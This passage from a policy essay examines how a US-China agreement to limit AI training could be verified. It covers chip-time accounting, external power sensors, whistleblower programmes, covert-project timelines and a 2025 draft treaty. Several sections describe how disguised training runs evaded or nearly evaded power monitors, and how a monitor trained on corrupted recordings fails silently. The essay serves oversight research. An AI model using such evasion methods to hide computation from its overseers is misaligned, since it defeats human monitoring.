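Negotiators could also spare inspectors from having to prove what a chip was doing. The ABM Treaty made explanations voluntary, but an AI agreement could require them. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can take a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. An AI agreement could go further and require operators to account for nearly all of their chips' time. Inspectors would then only have to show that a large amount of that time was unexplained.

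### Accounting for the chips' time

The six-layer scheme that Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 is built around this kind of accounting. Operators would declare what chips they own and what they use them for, including the models, data and code. A verifier would then check four things:

1. The operator really did the work it declared.
2. That work complies with the rules.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
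4. There are no hidden data centres or large scattered stocks of chips.

A cheat would choose whichever of these checks is weakest, so a scheme is only about as good as its worst one. The fourth requires the search for hidden sites and chips. The third is the hardest inside a known data centre, because a forbidden run could take up a small part of a very large site. Take the run of 145,000 chips for 100 days and a site the size of Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s:

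145,000 chips × 100 days = 14.5 million chip-days

1.1 million chips × 365 days ≈ 400 million chip-days

14.5 ÷ 400 ≈ 3.6%

An operator who could leave 3.6 percent of a year's chip time unexplained would have enough for the whole run. Verifiers would struggle to measure computation that precisely. They could estimate it from the site's power use, but computation per watt varies with the task, the temperature and the age of the hardware. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained one of its models, the time of day alone changed the training speed by 1 to 2 percent.

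To check the declared work, a verifier could re-run random pieces of it on separate chips and compare the results. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 3.6 percent of the records are false, a random sample of 82 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 samples would have a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting of 0.1 percent. Sampling therefore takes little effort, but it can only test work that the operator has recorded, so it would miss a forbidden run left out of the records.

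Re-running a calculation can give a slightly different answer even when nobody has cheated, for instance because the chips add rounded numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues list six such causes for models in use and propose a remedy for each. A harder problem is that a cheat may be able to construct records that pass the comparison without having done the work, and researchers don't yet have complete tests for that.

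Scientific simulations have to be handled separately, because a check designed for AI training may not work on them. The operator could move them to ordinary processors, or let inspectors read the code if it isn't secret. Neither option suits a classified weapons simulation that needs AI chips, and a government might well claim to be running one to hide forbidden AI work.

Inspectors could do some of the work without new technology. They could count chips and install cameras. They could also look for hidden rooms and cables, as nuclear inspectors do when they compare a plant with its declared design. Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors this access can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet.

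They also propose limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to everything outside. Such a group can still answer customers' questions, because text requires little data, but it can't efficiently take part in a large training run, which requires the chips to exchange far more. Like the periphery rule, this limit would allow one use and hamper another. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without needing to see any code. The limit could probably be imposed with small changes to existing equipment, but it would also interfere with lawful training.

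### Tests of power sensors in 2026

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 examined whether a verifier could recognise training by measuring electricity. Chips report their power use, but the operator's software reads those figures and could falsify them, so all three studies used a sensor outside the operator's control.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was the update to the model's parameters at the end of each step, which the chip never performs when it is only answering questions.

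They then disguised the training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise without having shown it any examples of that disguise. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding another test raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and at the slowest speed the 100-day run would take almost 11 months.

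A verifier can't expect to think of every disguise in advance. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested software that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, also on one H200. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. When he hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted work, it detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

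The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but at that rate 145,000 chips would produce over 16,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them together, as they would during a large training run. A more serious weakness is that the monitor learns from recordings made on the operator's own chips. If the operator corrupts those recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Testing it on known training would expose some of these failures but not all. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

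A single power meter for the whole site would be much more practical than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm that training produces in a site's total power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Customers' requests arrive irregularly and produce no such rhythm. With two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

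Only one of eight disguises worked well against the method. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same increase applied at full scale, a run that needed 145,000 chips would need roughly 280,000 to 530,000 to finish on time, making the site much easier to find from outside.

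These are the most encouraging results so far, but the power data came from a computer model, not a real data centre. Anything else with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm, which might include scientific simulations that calculate and exchange data in regular steps. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. The autumn studies give some rates, but only for one chip or a simulated site.

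### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work at a data centre may know what it is for without measuring anything. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centres. A covert project of that size would have to keep hundreds of people quiet.

Inspectors could interview staff and look for contradictions. They could also protect whistleblowers by having all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to a secure office, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. There, each employee would read the parts of the employer's declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts were true. Rewards and an offer of asylum might encourage people to speak. All this needs little new technology, so governments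 could set it up quickly.

Biopreparat is a reason for caution about relying on insiders, because none of its tens of thousands of employees became a source for the West until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. He had no protected way to report the work from inside the Soviet Union, so a formal reporting programme might do better. But a government willing to break the agreement could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. AI systems may also take over more of the work, leaving fewer people to interview.

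The two 2025 proposals disagree on how much verification should rely on people. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers, each able in principle to verify compliance by itself. The other three are security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Harack and colleagues think methods based on people are too unreliable to be the main way of verifying an agreement, though useful as a second check. The Soviet record supports Harack and colleagues' view, at least for a closed society.

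### Commercial and military secrets

An inspector who can see everything a data centre does could also steal an AI model by copying its parameters, along with any customers' medical records or military plans held at the same site. Governments have refused visits when much less was at stake, as the Soviet leadership did over the ageing lasers at Sary-Shagan.

Both proposals address this with a data centre that the two sides secure together. The operator would bring in its models and data, the verifier would bring in its tests, and only a short result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", would leave the building. The operator would control what information got out, and the verifier would check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

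The verifier also has to know that the data brought to this building are the data from the original work. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for that purpose. It would sit on the connections between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data change, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later pick some and require the operator to bring the matching data to the shared data centre for testing.

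The two sides would not have to trust any one processor, which matters because a complex chip can contain a hidden flaw that neither side could find. Simple optical splitters would copy the light in the cable, so the operator could see exactly what the verifier was receiving. The gateway would also rewrite the parts of each message where the operator could hide information.

So far the gateway is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they leave the re-running and the compliance tests to others. The gateway is meant to stop results from leaving unrecorded, but it would not prevent a forbidden run. It would fail if somebody carried the results out on a disk or sent them over a cable that the inspectors had missed.

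Chips with confidential computing offer another way to run tests on private data. The operator and the verifier agree on a program, and the chip runs it on data that neither can see. Leading AI chips already have versions of this, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to test a model confidentially. Harack and colleagues therefore think it might be introduced quickly. Baker and colleagues expect that current versions can be broken, and they cite a graduate student who used a laptop to defeat a certified Intel security chip in 2020. A government's cyber agency should be able to do more than a student. Replacing four million H100s that turned out to be insecure would cost about $120 billion.

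These designs would protect secrets but make accusations somewhat less persuasive. Washington could point to a radar visible in civilian satellite pictures. A government that based an accusation on a test inside a sealed building could show outsiders the result but not the data behind it.

### How ready the checks are

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this estimate on deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

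- Developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly reduce the computation needed.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- An agreement may have to cover even that secret work.

New security features in chips would take several years to design and spread. Harack and colleagues think separate devices could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work, but that seems optimistic for a complete system. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping errors small could require a sensor or recording device for every chip, or millions in total. They also think a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. The power studies of 2026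 are part of that research, but they are a long way from producing a device that both the United States and China would accept in their data centres.

The five years matter because the forbidden run may need far fewer chips by the end of them. If the computation it needs falls by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier example, it would need only about 600 chips after five years. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover a run of that size. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do, and they don't claim that anyone could prevent a given capability forever. The Oxford proposals are meant to cover small data centres too, but inspectors would then have many more buildings to visit.

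### What no present method reaches

A researcher can work out an idea for a better algorithm on paper, without a data centre, and pass it on in conversation. Baker and colleagues note that algorithms and training data take up very little physical space. Inspectors could count every chip in a country without learning that somebody had found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation.

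Small experiments are nearly as hard to check. A few dozen chips could test an idea before anyone used it in a large run, and their power use would be smaller than the error in measuring a big site's consumption. Some consumer graphics cards are almost as powerful as specialised AI chips, so a team could also experiment outside any declared data centre. To monitor all of this, inspectors would have to check universities, small companies and private homes.

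Another gap is small-scale use of a finished model, because a military unit or a group of hackers might need only a few chips to run a dangerous one. For AI in weapons, Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work, because the devices move around and armed forces won't want anyone to examine them.

An agreement could restrict research directly. Baker and colleagues mention rules on algorithmic experiments, but only those that need a lot of computing. To detect the smaller ones, a foreign government would depend on informers, who would have to recognise which of many small experiments was the important one.

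## How soon a covert AI project would have to be found, and what must follow

Soviet builders had been working on the Krasnoyarsk radar for about two years when American photo interpreters found it, and the Soviet government took another six years to admit the violation. The United States could tolerate both delays because the radar was still unfinished when the admission came. A covert AI project could finish much sooner. The forbidden training run in the earlier example takes 100 days, and a state that has trained a model can copy it.

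### How fast AI is improving

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure. Over two years, as long as satellites missed the radar, the tasks AI systems can complete would get about 50 times longer at the slower rate and almost 300 times longer at the faster one.

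Neither rate is a safe guide to the next two years. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that length by the spring of 2026. The trend also describes companies that keep buying more chips. A covert project might have only the chips it had managed to hide, so it would probably progress more slowly.

### The time left to respond

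For the radar, the warning time was the construction time minus the time before discovery. An AI project's data centre may already exist, so the calculation has to start from the time the project needs to reach whatever capability the other side fears:

time to respond = work left × slowdown − time before discovery

The work left is how long a leading company, using all its compute, would need to reach the covert project's goal from the same starting point. The slowdown is how many times longer the covert project takes because it has less compute.

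The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, has estimated the slowdown for a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the best guess is that with a tenth of the compute, progress would be six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second factor of ten, which is a further assumption, a hundredth of the compute would make it 36 times slower:

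| Work left at a leading company's pace | Time needed with a tenth of the compute | Time needed with a hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 years (3.5 to 8) | 36 years (12 to 64) |
| 3 months | 18 months (11 to 24) | 9 years (3 to 16) |
| 1 month | 6 months (3.5 to 8) | 3 years (1 to 5) |

Suppose a covert AI project has a tenth of the compute it would need to finish in three months. If the other side finds it after a year, the project is still six months from finishing, which is the same as the notice period for leaving the ABM Treaty. If the other side takes as long as American satellites took to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, the project finishes before it is found. With a hundredth of the compute, it would still be more than six years from finishing after that same delay.

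These times are probably too long, because a covert project could use every algorithm that other researchers publish and might start with less work left than expected. One critic of the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about eight months behind American ones, but a government that stole the parameters of a leading model would start level with its makers. Even without theft, it could close part of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

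### The estimate that 98.5 percent of chips can be found

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The agreement delays superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all intellectual work, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can only delay superintelligence until the world is ready, not prevent it.

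A commenter on the AI Futures Project's list of further work quotes the main estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is ten times as many chips as the forbidden run in the earlier example needs, enough to finish it in about ten days.

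The better-known figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a writer who contributed some text to the scenario. According to the post, the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly by finding the big data centres and following the sales records of Nvidia and TSMC. A project that used the other 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. But a government could leave one of those data centres out of its declaration.

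The blog post applies the 98.5 percent figure to China's chips, but the supplement's interval is a share of the whole world's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million worldwide, or 14 percent. If that share still held when the deal began, hiding 1.4 percent of the world's compute would mean hiding a tenth of China's own, and the United States would have accounted for only about 90 percent of the chips it was most worried about.

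Past smuggling is another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. The median is over 3 percent of the world total that ChinaTalk uses, and twice the share that Plan A expects to go untraced. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of those chips, and Epoch AI inferred the rest.

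Many smuggled chips may be in data centres that American intelligence knows about, so they aren't necessarily hidden. A deal would also give access to company records and buildings that Epoch AI's analysts can't see. But Chinese buyers acquired these chips before any deal was in prospect, so a government could have a secret stock without starting to divert chips a year ahead, as the supplement assumes it would.

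Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they still have "substantial uncertainty". They don't know whether governments could tell early on that they had made it impossible to steal model parameters, or how much a project could gain from distillation. Most of their uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

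The median of 1.5 million is the stock a covert project could start with, and it doesn't account for the chance that the project is discovered later. One branch of the scenario follows a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has some 200 million. The AI Futures Project is very confident that by 2040 in the scenario, better technology would have ruled out any covert project. Even without that technology, it thinks a project with 500,000 would very likely be discovered, but it is less sure of this. It hopes for AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets, and for reliable lie detectors, though no government could count on either today.

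### Better algorithms and idle chips

Several readers objected that the plan relies too heavily on compute. One argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if both governments had such an algorithm, each could use it without the other knowing. The slowdown would then hardly matter, because a small hidden stock of chips would be enough to build superintelligence.

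Plan A makes this problem worse in one way, because it requires companies to publish their research, which a covert project could read. The AI Futures Project proposes holding back new algorithms and letting progress come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy. It also proposes steering companies towards methods that work only at large scale. One commenter thought about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale anyway. If that is right, a small project would gain little from the published research. The AI Futures Project lists this among the questions it would like others to study.

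The AI Futures Project reports a different worry, raised by the researcher Tom Davidson. Under the plan, the two countries would build up huge numbers of chips while forbidding some of the research the chips could do. Davidson called this "dry tinder" because each government could turn its chips to that research very quickly if the agreement collapsed. Arms controllers in 1972 would have recognised this danger as breakout, which the ABM Treaty addressed by limiting radars. The equivalent for AI would be to limit the chips and let algorithms improve, which the AI Futures Project agrees would be easier to enforce.

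### What the other side could do

Demolishing the radar restored the warning time that the United States had lost. A finished AI model is harder to get rid of, because its owner can keep a copy and claim to have deleted it. Daley (2026) concludes in *Proving the Negative* that a monitoring system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after the violator has trained and copied the model.

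A government that found the project sooner could restart its own development. If it still had a hundred times as much compute as the covert project, it would quickly overtake it. But restarting would end the agreement and bring back the race both sides had wanted to avoid. The government could also apply pressure and wait, as the United States did for years over the radar. Sabotage would be faster, but the government would have to know where the chips were.

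As a last resort, Plan A relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's declared data centres, though it would lose its own in doing so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a later critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while it works. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents shout and threaten each other until they reach a bargain.

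The critic adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radars can detect a missile launch, so each side knows what would trigger retaliation. With AI, governments might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagree about whether a project is dangerous. A government might also destroy the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as expecting its rival's economy to suffer more than its own.

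One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that it would accept a better proposal, and that even loose bargaining with full information would improve on the present. The objection stands even if that is so. The Reagan administration faced the same gap between protesting about the radar and abandoning the treaty. Destroying declared data centres would also leave the hidden one running, with a larger share of whatever compute remained. The threat to destroy them could deter a government from starting a covert project, but carrying it out would do little to stop a project already under way.

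Daley suggests preparing smaller steps in advance. Chips would report on a run while it was still under way, and the other side could quickly demand access to a suspicious site. If the answer did not satisfy that side, it could require more inspections or suspend access to its market. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

### A draft treaty from 2025

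In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect present methods to lead to an AI that nobody can control, and want to halt development, possibly for decades, until somebody has solved that problem.

Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the limits compare as follows:

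- 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitored threshold and about five years to reach the ban.
- About 290 chips would reach the ban in 100 days, drawing roughly 0.4 megawatts.

No satellite would pick out a site that small. The draft borrows the ABM Treaty's language on national technical means (NTM), but Scher and colleagues think NTM alone would not be enough, so they add the tracking of new chips and continuous access for inspectors to the chips in use. A party that suspects a hidden site can draw on whistleblowers, interviews, power records and its own intelligence, and the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, while the United States and China would keep their own means of checking each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means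 of monitoring AI compute now, which they could do without a treaty.

A ban that 290 chips can break is easier to violate than one that takes 145,000, but a small violation would not be very dangerous at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that companies had already used four or five times the banned amount on models such as DeepSeek-R1, so a cheat who slightly exceeded the limit would be repeating work that others had finished by 2025. A low limit gives warning time because the violator is still far from building anything very dangerous when it first breaks the rule. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve, which is why the draft also restricts research into them.

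An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The draft allows the council to grow, but while it has only two members, neither can outvote the other, so a dispute between them could deadlock it just as the dispute over the radar deadlocked the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The draft differs more from the ABM Treaty in its enforcement measures. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, if those failed, disrupt the forbidden project. A threat of force would make delay riskier for the violator. It would also make a false accusation much more dangerous, and neither government would readily accept the other's judgement about when to act.

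Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would have been technically sufficient in 2025, though they warn that later advances could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### How much missed cheating is acceptable

No scheme would find every chip, so governments would have to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. They faced the same decision in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

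Neither number came from seismology. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of a year's 100 unexplained tremors were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would catch at least one test 27 percent of the time with three visits and 53 percent of the time with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But a president could not calculate whether a 27 percent risk of being caught was enough to deter Khrushchev, or whether a few undetected tests would matter. Each government also had to weigh the inspections against the spying they would make possible.

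The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Opponents of a ban also argued in the dispute that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and this argument was never fully answered. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where somebody could present any imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that an agreement can't be verified.

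Whether 98.5 percent is good enough is therefore partly a political question. A government that thinks the hidden chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous might accept the risk, while one that fears a sudden improvement in algorithms might reject even 99.9 percent. Better monitoring would not necessarily make them agree, because data that reveal a forbidden run can also reveal how a rival organises its research. Daley thinks the rival would then restrict access, uncertainty would grow, and critics at home would demand still more intrusive checks.

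He thinks joint experiments could slow this cycle, and he points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the system for verifying a complete test ban. Twenty years would be far too long for AI, so he proposes short rounds of testing that begin before the governments fix their positions.

### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the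 White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the American wording, but it kept using its own.

By November the published results were modest. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 November. He said the dialogue had been established and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel.

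The September announcement gave no starting date for the channel, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. The announcement also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

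The dialogue can't yet do what the SCC did. The SCC had a treaty to apply, so an American delegate could name a radar and the article it violated. The United States and China have announced no limit on AI development, so neither can accuse the other of violating one. The incident channel also depends on a government wanting to report something. It might report an accident so that the other side doesn't mistake it for an attack, but it would have no reason to report a covert project.

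The officials involved could still prepare for an agreement. The SCC's more useful work included settling what counted as a test in an ABM mode and when a government had to announce a new test range. American and Chinese specialists could begin with similar questions, such as how to count the compute in a training run that several companies share. They could also agree on how quickly a government must answer questions about a suspicious site, because a covert project might need only a few months of delay. The ABM Treaty set no such deadline.
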